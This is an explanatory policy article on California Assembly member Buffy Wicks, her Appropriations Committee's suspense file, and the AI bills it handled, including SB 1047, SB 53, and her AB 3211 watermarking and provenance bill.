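# Buffy Wicks, California Assembly Appropriations chair, and the state's AI bills

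## Wicks's office, the suspense file and digital provenance

Buffy Wicks is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the 80-seat lower house of the state's legislature. Since late 2023 she has chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state and can stop or change almost any bill that costs money. The post gives her a hand in AI policy, although her own specialty is housing. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, had to get through her committee. Wicks has also written AI bills herself. Three of them concern labels that show where a picture, video or recording came from: AB 3211 failed in 2024, AB 853 became law in 2025 and AB 2713 became law in 2026. (AB and SB stand for Assembly Bill and Senate Bill, after the house where a bill starts.)

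CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet that covers California politics, counts Wicks among the architects of the grassroots organizing that helped elect Barack Obama president in 2008 in its profile *Buffy Wicks*. She then served as deputy director of the White House Office of Public Engagement, and won her Assembly seat in 2018. She became known there for her work on housing, most recently a 2025 measure to exempt most urban housing projects from the state's main environmental review law. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed her Appropriations chair in late 2023.

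Wicks won another term in November 2026. Her only opponent, Mark Rendon of the Green Party, had 36,443 votes, or 21.5%, in the unfinished count reported on November 12 in *California's Few Minor Party Candidates on the General Election Ballot* (Winger, 2026). Her old term ends on December 7, according to Ballotpedia's *Buffy Wicks*, and *Capitol Briefs* (Ehisen, 2026) gives the same date for the end of the Legislature's recess. The Speaker appoints committee chairs and can replace them, so her reelection does not guarantee that she will still chair Appropriations after that. She held the post through the session now ending. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Hearings* (2026) lists her as chair in May 2026, and she ran the committee's big August hearing.

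### How a bill becomes law in California

An Assembly bill that would cost the state money goes through six steps.

1. A subject committee hears the bill and votes on whether it is good policy. For AI labeling bills this is usually the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), a staff analysis of one of Wicks's bills, has the words "Fiscal: Yes" at the top, which means that the bill must go to Appropriations next.
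2. The Appropriations Committee looks at the cost. It can pass the bill, change it or keep it.
3. The whole Assembly votes on the floor. Most bills need 41 votes.
4. The Senate repeats the process, with its own subject committee, its own appropriations committee and its own floor vote.
5. If the Senate changed the text, the bill returns to the Assembly, whose members vote on whether to accept the changes. This vote is called concurrence.
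6. The governor signs or vetoes the bill, or lets it become law without a signature.

A Senate bill takes the same route with the houses reversed. Wicks's committee therefore considers Assembly bills early, before either house has voted on them, and Senate bills late, after the full Senate has approved them. At that point, a Senate bill such as SB 1047 has only the Assembly floor vote, concurrence and the governor's decision ahead of it. The Senate must concur in any change the committee makes, and because the session has only weeks left by then, a senator who dislikes the change has little time to bargain over it.

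Because the Appropriations Committee reviews bills for cost, it sees bills on many subjects. Its agenda for May 6, 2026 listed more than 200, including bills on dental hygienists, meme coins, wildfire grants and customer service chatbots. The chair's own bills are not exempt from this review, and several of Wicks's were on the agenda, including one on the age signals that apps receive from phones and computers.

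### The suspense file

Most bills that would cost little leave the committee at an ordinary hearing like that one. If a bill would cost more than $150,000 a year from any state fund, the committee places it on the suspense file, a list of bills that it decides together at a single hearing. It holds one such hearing in the spring for Assembly bills and another in August for Senate bills.

The suspense file is meant to let the committee compare bills with each other and with the money available. The spring timing helps because the governor publishes a revised budget in mid-May. In 2025, the committee met on May 23, about a week after that revision, to consider 666 Assembly bills. At the August 2026 hearing, it considered 293 Senate bills.

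There are three usual outcomes. "Do pass" sends the bill to the floor unchanged. "Do pass as amended" sends it on with changes, which can be small or can remove its main provisions. "Hold in committee" keeps the bill where it is, which normally kills it. The transcript of the May 2025 hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), contains many examples of each. A bill to set up a recovery fund for small businesses and nonprofits passed, but with an amendment that removed the money. A bill to fully staff the state fire service did not pass.

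In the first year of the Legislature's two-year session, the committee has a fourth option, which is to make a bill a "two-year bill" that stays in committee and can still be taken up the following year. Wicks told the May 2025 hearing that these bills were worthwhile and needed more discussion. The option is of no use in the second year because the session is about to end, so a bill on the August 2026 list either advanced or died.

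The hearing consists mostly of reading results aloud. In May 2025 Wicks took the bills in alphabetical order by author and read each one's number, subject and result. If the committee had changed a bill, she usually added a phrase about the change. If it had held a bill, she said so and moved on. She also read out a short code for the vote, such as "Republicans not voting", which stands for a set pattern of votes. The only motion, made at the start, covered every bill that was going to pass, and no one objected.

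The suspense file procedure leaves almost no room for the committee to explain its decisions. Witnesses have had their chance to testify at earlier hearings, and members have settled the outcomes before the suspense hearing begins. The committee can hold a bill without a motion, so no member has to vote against it, and the chair doesn't have to give a reason. At the August 2026 hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026), Wicks joked before starting on the list that "hopefully, everyone returns my phone calls after today."

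Critics of the suspense file, including advocates, reporters and legislators who have lost bills there, have complained for years that it lets the Assembly's leaders kill bills for political reasons and blame the budget. If a powerful industry opposes a bill, or a floor vote on it would embarrass members, the committee can hold it without outsiders knowing whether the bill's cost played any part.

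Wicks defends holding bills on fiscal grounds. In May 2025 she said the state could not afford new programs, offices or agencies that year, so "a lot of good but expensive bills" would fail, including some she had written or co-written. In her opening remarks as chair in August 2026, she gave two general reasons for holding a bill: it may duplicate existing law, or it may take money from something the state needs more. She added that the governor would weigh the surviving bills in much the same way.

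This is a good argument for having a suspense file, because hundreds of bills can each look affordable alone but be far too expensive together, and somebody has to choose among them. It is a much weaker argument for not explaining the choices. The public can see the staff's cost estimate for a bill, but not why the committee held that bill and passed another that cost the same.

The amendments do not always look like budget work. In May 2025 the committee rewrote a home insurance bill so that insurers could not drop a customer because of an aerial photograph more than 180 days old. In August 2026 it amended a wildlife bill to allow, among other things, dogs to pursue wolves in certain circumstances. These changes may save the state some money, but they are policy decisions. The official result also does not show who wanted a change. The chair announces it, but the idea may have come from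 the bill's author, the Speaker, the governor's staff or a lobbyist. Sometimes the chair says that the amendments are the author's own. Otherwise, an outcome in Wicks's committee is weak evidence of what she thinks about a bill.

### Provenance, explained with one photograph

The bills Wicks has written are better evidence. The three on labels share a technical vocabulary and respond to the spread of AI-made content that people take for real. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a multinational company that lost $25.6 million through its Hong Kong office after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The committee's staff argue that a reliable way to identify AI-made content would eliminate many such problems, but they concede that no single solution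 exists yet.

Suppose someone in Oakland photographs a flooded street with a phone. The saved file contains the picture, which is a grid of colored dots, and metadata, which is information stored beside the picture. The metadata may include the phone's model, the date and time, and the exact place where the photographer stood.

Provenance data records where a file came from and how it was changed. California law defines it by its purpose, to let people verify the "authenticity, origin, or history of modification" of digital content. The data can be stored in the metadata or in the picture itself. For the flood photograph, it might show that the picture was taken with a phone camera at 4:10 p.m. and cropped in an editing program an hour later.

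Some provenance data is private. A photographer may want to show that a picture is real without revealing where they live. The law therefore has a narrower category, system provenance data, for information about the device or service, or about the content's authenticity, that nobody could reasonably trace to a particular user.

Anyone with the right software can edit ordinary metadata, so a date in a file proves little by itself. A digital signature makes it more trustworthy. The phone's software computes a short code from the picture and its provenance data, then signs that code with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the date from Tuesday to Monday. A valid signature shows who vouches for the information and that it has not changed since it was signed. It does not show that the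 scene was real, because a phone will also sign a photograph of a staged flood.

A watermark is a mark in the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo across the corner of the flood picture, or invisible, like a pattern of tiny pixel changes that only software can detect. Watermarking is more developed for images and video than for text, where the committee's staff say it is far less clear how a watermark should work.

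A latent disclosure is a statement of origin that software can read but a person does not notice. If an AI system had made the flood picture, the latent disclosure might name the company, the version of the system and the time, and it could be metadata or an invisible watermark. A manifest disclosure is one that a person can easily see or hear, such as the words "made with AI" printed across the image. A visible watermark is a manifest disclosure if it states that AI was used, but a company logo alone may not make that clear to the viewer.

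A picture can easily lose its provenance data, even by accident. If a neighbor sees the real flood photograph online and posts a screenshot of it, the screenshot is a new file. The original metadata is gone, along with any signature stored there, and any metadata in the new file describes the screenshot. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but the committee's staff warn that screenshot tools, file compression and editing programs can remove watermarks fairly easily too. A missing label is therefore poor evidence of whether a picture is real, because real photographs and AI fakes can both lose their labels.

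The opposite error is also possible, and someone can cause it on purpose. A person who wants to discredit the flood photograph can feed it into an AI image generator and ask for the same picture back, which the committee's staff compare to using a copy machine. The new picture looks the same but carries the generator's watermark, so software that checks for the mark will label a genuine photograph as AI-made. The label is correct in the narrow sense that an AI system produced the file, but people who trust it will wrongly think the street did not flood.

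## SB 1047, other AI bills in committee and Wicks's stated views

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have regulated developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan and test whether a model could help someone cause "critical harm", such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

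SB 1047 had changed several times when it reached Wicks's committee in July 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists amendments on June 5, June 20 and July 3, as the bill went through two Assembly policy committees. By then it had divided the AI industry. CalMatters listed Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup investor Y Combinator among the opponents, who feared compliance costs and legal liability for developers who release their models openly. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several former OpenAI employees supported it.

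### Anthropic's letter to Wicks

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent Wicks, as Appropriations chair, a "support if amended" letter on SB 1047 and copied Wiener. The company did not support the bill as written, but promised to if the Legislature made all the changes it listed. If the final committee made only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the result.

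Anthropic agreed with the bill's aim. It wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by themselves, and it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. It objected to the state judging in advance whether a plan was good enough. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own plan and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building AI models might well write the wrong practices into its standards.

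The letter proposed deterrence instead. Companies would choose what went into their safety plans, but would have to publish them and be honest about following them. If a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage) then happened, the quality of the plan would help to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. For example, if a developer skipped a test for bioweapons knowledge that its competitors all ran, and a terrorist then used its model to make a weapon, the developer could share liability for the terrorist's attack. The letter contrasted this with a laptop maker, which has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product.

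The weakness of this proposal is that a lawsuit comes after the catastrophe, when damages cannot undo mass casualties and may exceed what the company can pay. The July version of the bill would have let the state act against a bad plan before anyone was hurt, which is better if regulators can recognize a bad plan. Anthropic's case depends on the claim that regulators could not do this in 2024.

The letter also made many smaller requests of the Legislature, including that it drop a rule on uniform pricing and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Other requests were to extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days and to narrow the protections for whistleblowers.

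### The amendments of August 15

The committee passed the bill with amendments on August 15. The fullest plain-language account of the changes is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a supporter of the bill who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its sponsors. The table compares the changes he describes with the requests in Anthropic's letter.

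| Subject | Before | After | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes its main duties, overseen by a nine-member board | No new division; the agency could only raise the threshold for covered models |
| Criminal penalties | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers submit statements of compliance; no new criminal liability | Remove perjury and criminal penalties |
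| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | Make the plan's quality a factor in "reasonable care" after a catastrophe |
| Enforcement before harm | The state can seek large penalties although no harm has occurred | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Act only on missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks |
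| Fine-tuned models | No permanent spending threshold | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on fine-tuning | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard from the outcome to the developer's conduct. A developer would no longer have to be confident that its model would not cause a catastrophe, but would have to do what a reasonable person would have done in its place. Courts already use that test in ordinary negligence cases. It would give a careful company a much better defense if its model caused harm that no one expected.

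The limit on early enforcement probably weakened the bill most. A company with a poor safety plan would no longer face a fine for the plan alone. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, but Calvin acknowledges that the bar for such an order is high.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually to adapt it to a particular job. After the amendments, a startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning someone else's large model would have no duties under the bill. Anthropic's version would have exempted more developers. If the original model had cost $500 million, the threshold for fine-tuning spending would have been $50 million.

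The company got much of what it wanted, including the end of the pricing rule. But the bill kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline, and gave the Government Operations Agency the power to issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. Ari Kagan, a cosponsor who cofounded the AI toolmaker Momentum, told CalMatters that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, though he still supported it.

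### Did Wicks's committee amend the bill?

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024), its official list of results, records SB 1047 as "Do pass as amended" but does not identify who wanted the amendments. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited "California lawmakers" with accepting proposals from Anthropic and others, but that phrase does not identify which lawmakers wanted the changes either.

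SB 1047 was one of 315 bills on the suspense file at the hearing, and Wicks spoke two sentences about it, according to CalMatters's transcript. She passed it "with author's amendments" that changed the reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the CalCompute provisions. She did not mention the regulator, perjury or the standard of care. For many other bills she said only "as amended", so the reference to the author was probably deliberate.

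Other accounts agree with her. Pluribus News reported that Wiener agreed to several amendments before the committee vote, based on feedback from Anthropic and other AI experts. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* also credits Wiener with the changes, although it wrongly places the committee in the Senate. Calvin also attributes them to Wiener.

Wiener accepted the amendments and presented them as his own. Anthropic had asked for many of them in a letter that Wicks received. She announced the result and let the bill go forward. None of these accounts describes her asking for a change or making one a condition of passage.

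That does not rule out pressure from the chair. Wiener knew that the committee could hold his bill without giving a reason, and an author in that position may offer amendments he would not otherwise have chosen. Amendments offered under pressure would still be labeled "author's amendments." The budget is also a poor explanation for the whole package. Wicks opened the hearing by saying that the state's constrained budget weighed on the committee's decisions, and dropping a new state agency saves money, but the changes to the standard of care and to fine-tuning were mainly about what developers owed the public.

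### Wicks's vote, the veto and SB 53

Wicks voted for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists her among the ayes in a 48 to 16 vote on August 28. Early reports put the vote at 48 to 15 (CalMatters), 41 to 9 (Los Angeles Times) and 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Assembly members can add or change votes after the first count, which probably explains at least some of the differences.

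This vote is better evidence of her position than anything that happened in her committee. Seven Democrats voted no and more than a dozen members did not vote, so she had room to do either. However, the roll call does not record her reasons, and Assembly Member Steve Bennett, rather than Wicks, presented the bill on the floor.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. By then the amendments had softened Anthropic's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The Los Angeles Times noted that this was not an endorsement. OpenAI still opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to regulate the most powerful models. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting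 could be just as dangerous.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. It resembles the publication and honesty parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, but without the liability that was meant to make companies take their plans seriously. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for.

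SB 53 also went through Wicks's committee, and the signs of committee influence are stronger for that bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), dated August 29, lists two changes. The committee struck a requirement for audits by outside experts and raised the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million. In the final law, the $500 million refers to annual revenue. The list does not label these changes as the author's amendments, although it uses that label for four other Wiener bills.

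This suggests, but does not prove, that the committee imposed the changes. The same list also omits the phrase from an amendment that added an urgency clause to Wiener's transit tax bill. Authors often want urgency clauses, which let a law take effect immediately, so the committee may not use the phrase consistently. Even if Wiener did not choose the SB 53 changes, the list does not show who did.

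### Other AI bills in the committee

The committee treated the other AI bills on its August 2025 list in very different ways:

- **SB 7**, on employers' use of automated decision systems, passed after the committee removed workers' right to appeal a decision, narrowed employers' duties and exempted some workplaces with union contracts. Newsom later vetoed it.
- **SB 69**, which would have set up an AI program in the state Department of Justice, died in committee.
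- **SB 833**, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, became a two-year bill.
- **SB 243**, on companion chatbots, passed unchanged and became law.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee describes the amendments to SB 7 but does not explain them, and it gives no reason for stopping SB 69 or delaying SB 833. Cost is a plausible reason for stopping SB 69, because a new program needs staff. Cost seems less likely to be the main reason for removing an appeal process from private workplaces.

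Two bills dealt with pricing algorithms, which companies use to set prices automatically. SB 295 passed with author's amendments that limited it to goods and commodities and exempted some insurers and credit reporting tools. The committee held SB 384. It may have thought one such bill was enough, since Wicks has given duplication as a general reason for holding bills, but that reason does not appear in the results.

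In May 2025 the committee narrowed AB 1064, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on children's use of AI. The version that Newsom later vetoed would have prohibited offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

On the day in 2024 that the committee passed SB 1047, it held SB 893, which would have created an AI research hub, and SB 933, on AI-generated images. Wicks announced both results without giving a reason, according to CalMatters. The committee also passed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, with author's amendments that delayed its start. Wicks's own AB 853 later amended that law.

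These results are inconsistent with Wicks simply blocking or simply promoting AI regulation. The bills differed too much in cost, opposition and support from the Assembly's leaders to support any further conclusion about her approach.

Wicks has an advantage when the committee considers her own bills, because she has a large say over the decision and works with the staff who prepare the cost estimates. But some of her bills have died there too, and those that pass may simply be cheap or popular. To show that the committee favors her bills, one would need to find another member's bill with similar content, costs and support that it treated worse.

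One bill on the 2025 list, SB 371, was a senator's bill on insurance for ride-hailing companies. The committee amended it so that it would take effect only if Wicks's AB 1340 did. The amendment carried out a deal that Newsom and legislative leaders had reached with Uber and Lyft, which gave the companies cheaper insurance requirements and their drivers a path to a union. Wicks took part in the deal, but several people made it outside the committee, so the amendment does not show that she used another member's bill to protect her own.

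### What Wicks has said and done on AI

Wicks has rarely explained publicly her views on the most powerful AI models. Her remarks at the August 2024 hearing were about the budget and procedure. She has a fuller record on children's online safety and the news business, where AI was one part of a larger subject.

Wicks wrote AB 1043, which Newsom signed in October 2025. Starting in January 2027, it requires the companies behind operating systems such as iOS and Android to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. An app can then request a signal that gives the user's age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult) but not the birth date. The law covers apps in general, so an AI chatbot would receive the same signal as a game.

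The main attraction is privacy. A family enters the child's age once, and nobody has to upload an identity card or a photograph of the child's face to every app. The drawback is that the age may be wrong, since the law does not require anyone to check it. If a 12-year-old's account is set up as an adult's, every app on the phone will treat the child as an adult. Google and Meta both supported the bill, which burdened them much less than laws in Utah and Texas that require app stores to verify ages and get parents' consent.

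Wicks's AB 886 would have made large online platforms pay publishers for using their journalism. On August 21, 2024, a week before the SB 1047 floor vote, she announced an agreement she had negotiated with Google to replace the bill. Google and the state would put nearly $250 million over five years into a fund for California newsrooms and a separate AI "accelerator", a program to develop AI tools for journalism and other fields. Wicks presented the agreement as a way to get money from technology companies to newsrooms without new taxes.

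Journalists' unions denounced the agreement. They had wanted a law requiring Google to pay, and they objected to a private settlement that also funded AI, which they feared could replace some of their members. The agreement also depended on state money, and in 2025 Newsom cut the state's planned first contribution from $30 million to $10 million.

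## AB 3211, the 2024 watermarking bill that did not pass

AB 3211 was the first of Wicks's three labeling bills. It would have required AI companies to mark what their systems produce and large platforms to show those marks to users. The Legislature considered it in the same months as SB 1047, and it drew much less attention. But Dean W. Ball, then an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wrote in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that it might affect the AI industry even more than SB 1047.

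The bill began in February 2024 as a placeholder that made small wording changes to a law on website privacy policies, according to the texts, votes and staff analyses in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). Wicks put the watermarking rules into it on March 21. Its sponsor, the outside group that promoted it, was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of California Common Cause.

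Under the bill, AI companies would label artificial content, cameras and recorders would label real content, and platforms would display both sets of labels, according to *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), an April staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

*California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a June hearing, includes Wicks's case for the bill. She argued that people could no longer easily tell AI content from real content, which helped scammers, people who make fake sexual images and people who spread election disinformation. She said clear labels would make fakes harder to pass off as real, and banning tools designed to remove watermarks would make it harder for bad actors to produce unmarked content.

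### What changed between June and August

The bill would have placed duties on AI companies, sites that host AI models, large platforms and makers of recording devices such as cameras and phones. The table compares the June 24 text with the last text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), dated August 23. Both versions would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

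| Subject | June 24 | August 23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makers: marking | An imperceptible, "maximally indelible" watermark in all AI content, including text | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate", only if the system can make realistic content |
| AI makers: testing | Tests with outside experts before each release and every year; serious flaws reported within 96 hours | Tests before release of a new marking method; results to the state within 90 days |
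| AI makers: other duties | A public fingerprint database, chatbot consent notices and audited yearly risk reports | None of these |
| Hosting sites | No systems that lack the required watermark | No systems that do not allow their maker to add provenance data |
| Large platforms | Label all content, search for unmarked AI content and question uploaders | Label provenance data found in AI content; label content without readable data "unknown provenance" |
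| Recording devices | Offer users a watermark; update older devices if feasible | Offer users provenance data; update older devices if feasible and secure |
| Top penalty per violation | $500,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $50,000 | $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |

The August text also covered fewer platforms. The threshold rose from 1 million California users over a year to 2 million a month.

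The main change for AI companies was in the standard for marks. The earlier standard, "maximally indelible", meant as difficult to remove as possible with state-of-the-art techniques. The August text let a company weigh durability against image quality, follow accepted industry standards, and choose a method other than a watermark, such as signed metadata. It is unclear whether metadata alone would have been enough, since a screenshot removes it.

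The duties on recording devices changed least, but the August text made them less useful because it required platforms to display provenance data only when they found it in AI content. If the photographer of the flooded street had turned on the phone's new option, the platform would not have had to show viewers the resulting data.

### Removal and forgery

Four industry groups formed a coalition against the bill: TechNet, NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. They argued that watermarking technology was not ready, citing University of Maryland researchers who had broken every method then available and inserted fake marks into images. Cropping or resizing a picture could defeat some methods.

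Wicks replied that "no system is perfect", but that watermarks together with testing, disclosure and analysis of user behavior would make deception much harder and riskier. This answers the problem of removal better than the problem of forgery, because some people who post fakes will not bother to strip the watermark. A forged watermark, however, does more damage the more people trust watermarks. The bill required companies to test for forgery, but testing alone would not fix any weaknesses it found.

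The coalition claimed in June that no program could watermark text, but committee staff noted that Google had announced one the month before. A week later, in the analysis for the next hearing, the coalition instead described text watermarking as "still in its infancy." The August amendments removed text from the bill's lists of covered content. Wicks had already agreed in June to delay the first duties from early 2025 to July 2026, to give the technology time to improve.

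Ball objected that the meaning of "maximally indelible" would change as watermarks improved. If the industry settled on a standard by July 2026 and someone invented a stronger watermark six months later, companies would not know whether they had to switch, or how soon. The August text largely addressed this objection by referring to accepted standards.

He also warned that someone could strip the watermark from a fake, upload it as real and have the platform label it authentic. The June text would instead have required a platform that found no provenance data to label the content "unknown provenance". But it would also have required platforms to let users sign content as nonsynthetic, and a user could have falsely signed a fake. The August text dropped the signing requirement.

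Industry also objected that people would start to ignore labels if they appeared on every AI image, including art and satire. Limiting the duty on AI companies to systems that can make realistic content reduced this risk a little. The "unknown provenance" label probably increased it, because platforms would have had to put the label on huge numbers of ordinary photographs that carried no usable data.

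### Open-weight models and the hosting ban

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that other people can download the models and run them on their own computers. Many publish them on Hugging Face. The June text banned sites from offering generative AI systems for download unless the systems added the required watermark. Ball warned that this could force Hugging Face to take down most of its generative models. The risk depended on whether a model by itself counted as a "system", which the bill did not make clear.

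Suppose a graduate student in Berkeley trains a model that makes realistic pictures and posts it on Hugging Face with no watermark. A stranger downloads the model, uses it to make a picture of a flood that never happened, and posts the picture on a large social network.

Under the June text, the student would have broken the law. The bill had no minimum size for AI makers, so the student would have had to add a watermark, provide a free tool to read it, run tests with outside experts and keep a database of fingerprints. The student could not have kept the database, because strangers make the pictures on their own computers. Hugging Face would probably have broken the law too, by offering the model. The social network would have had to use state-of-the-art techniques to work out whether AI made the flood picture. If it found no provenance data, it would have had to label the picture "unknown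 provenance" and ask the uploader whether it was synthetic.

Under the August text, the student would still have broken the law, because the model makes realistic pictures and adds no provenance data to them. But complying would have been easier, since the student could have used another company's marking technology. Hugging Face would have been in a much better position, because it could have offered a system that allowed the maker to add provenance data "to the greatest extent possible", including with an outside vendor's tool. A model that works with such a tool might have met that standard even if the student had not used it. But the wording is vague, and a cautious site might still have removed unmarked models. The social network would have labeled the flood picture "unknown provenance", as it would a real photograph with no provenance data.

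Neither text solved the harder problem that a person who downloads a model may be able to switch off its watermark. To address this, the March 21 version would have banned the release of any system whose watermarking other people could remove, which would have ruled out most open-weight generative models. Amendments in April removed that ban but kept the requirement to test whether users could disable the watermark.

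### The fingerprint database and chatbot notices

The bill used "digital fingerprint" to mean a value computed from a file that can identify identical or similar files. The June text required any system capable of producing "potentially deceptive content" to store a fingerprint of each such item, with its provenance data, in a searchable public database. The advantage over marks was that if someone took a screenshot of an AI-made picture and lost its metadata, a viewer might still find a match in the database.

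The bill defined content as potentially deceptive if a reasonable person could mistake it for human work, and Ball pointed out that this covered almost any text a chatbot writes. A company might therefore have had to keep a database of nearly everything its system produced. The August text deleted this database, along with another in which platforms would have shared fingerprints of suspected fakes with each other and the state.

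It also deleted a requirement that chatbots get a user's consent at the start of every conversation. Ball supported telling people they were talking to an AI, but thought making them acknowledge it every time would be as annoying as the cookie notices on European websites.

### Privacy and cost

The March version raised the most serious privacy problems. It suggested that platforms detect fake text by checking users' typing rhythm and matching users to SIM cards. People could have certified their own work by uploading government identification. Cameras would have had to offer a watermark containing the user's name, off by default. The April amendments removed the typing and identification provisions, and by June 10 the bill excluded personal information, including location, from camera watermarks by default. The August text also let users decline provenance data altogether.

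Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, still opposed the bill. In April it had offered its support if Wicks amended the bill, but by June it was opposed. Its objections, as recorded by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, were mostly about the bill's breadth. The group wanted Wicks to focus on especially troublesome content and use language that did not favor particular technologies. The August text partly met both requests.

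The penalty was the biggest potential cost for companies. The June 10 text, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), set the maximum at $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. Senate staff called this "extremely excessive", and Wicks agreed to the lower June 24 amounts. The Legislature cut them again on August 23.

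The state would also have had costs. The Department of Technology, which was to enforce the bill, expected to spend "tens of millions of dollars annually", but its itemized figures total only $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. It warned that it might need to hire consultants at two or three times the cost of state employees, but even tripling the larger figure gives less than $10 million. The Senate analyses do not explain the difference. They also repeated the June estimate for the August text, although that text no longer required the department to write regulations.

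### Who supported and opposed it

In April the bill's supporters were mainly voting, civic and Asian American groups, and its opponents were the four industry groups. By June the supporters included the union federation SEIU California, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Steg.AI, which sells watermarking technology, had joined them by August 15.

Larger companies backed the bill later. OpenAI, Adobe and Digimarc, another watermarking company, joined the Senate's list of supporters between August 15 and August 25. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) reported OpenAI's support on August 26, when the company was still opposing SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wicks that new technology and standards could "help people understand the origin of content they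 find online", according to THE Journal's *California AI Watermarking Bill Supported by OpenAI* (2024).

Microsoft is not on the Senate's list, but *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (Jackson, 2024) reported on August 28 that it had also sent a letter of support. A trade group representing Microsoft and Adobe had earlier called the bill "unworkable" but came to accept it, according to *California's AI Safety Bill* (Vielma, 2024).

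The timing suggests that the August amendments helped win these companies over. The June text required a watermark, but the August text let companies use methods such as provenance metadata. OpenAI had already promised to add this metadata to its images, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the group that wrote the standard for it.

The four industry groups and Oakland Privacy were still listed as opponents on August 25. The listing is weak evidence of their view of the final text, because the Senate analysis reprinted an older argument from the coalition that platforms could not reliably detect content made with other companies' AI tools. The August text no longer required platforms to find such content if it carried no readable data.

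### From a unanimous vote to the inactive file

Two Assembly policy committees passed the bill 10 to 0. Wicks's Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file on May 8 and passed it unchanged on May 16, by 14 to 0. The full Assembly approved it 62 to 0 on May 22, with 18 members not voting.

The bill drew only a few no votes in the Senate, all from Republicans. The Judiciary Committee passed it 8 to 2 on June 18, and the Governmental Organization Committee passed it 10 to 2 on June 25. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which Wicks does not run, put it on the suspense file on August 5 and released it 4 to 2 on August 15, the same day Wicks's committee passed SB 1047.

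The two rounds of floor amendments followed on August 22 and 23. By August 26 the bill was ready for a full Senate vote. If the Senate had passed it, the Assembly would have had to accept the Senate's changes before the session ended on August 31.

The Senate never voted on AB 3211. On August 31 the bill went to the inactive file, a list of bills that are on the floor but not up for a vote, "at the request of Senator Gonzalez". The two-year session was over, so the bill could not advance any further. The official history in CalMatters gives no reason for the request and does not show whether Wicks agreed to it.

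## AB 853 and AB 2713, the labelling rules that became law

In the same session in which AB 3211 failed, the Legislature passed SB 942, a narrower labeling bill by Senator Josh Becker, a Menlo Park Democrat. Newsom signed it on September 19, 2024. It created the AI Transparency Act, which both of Wicks's later labeling bills amended.

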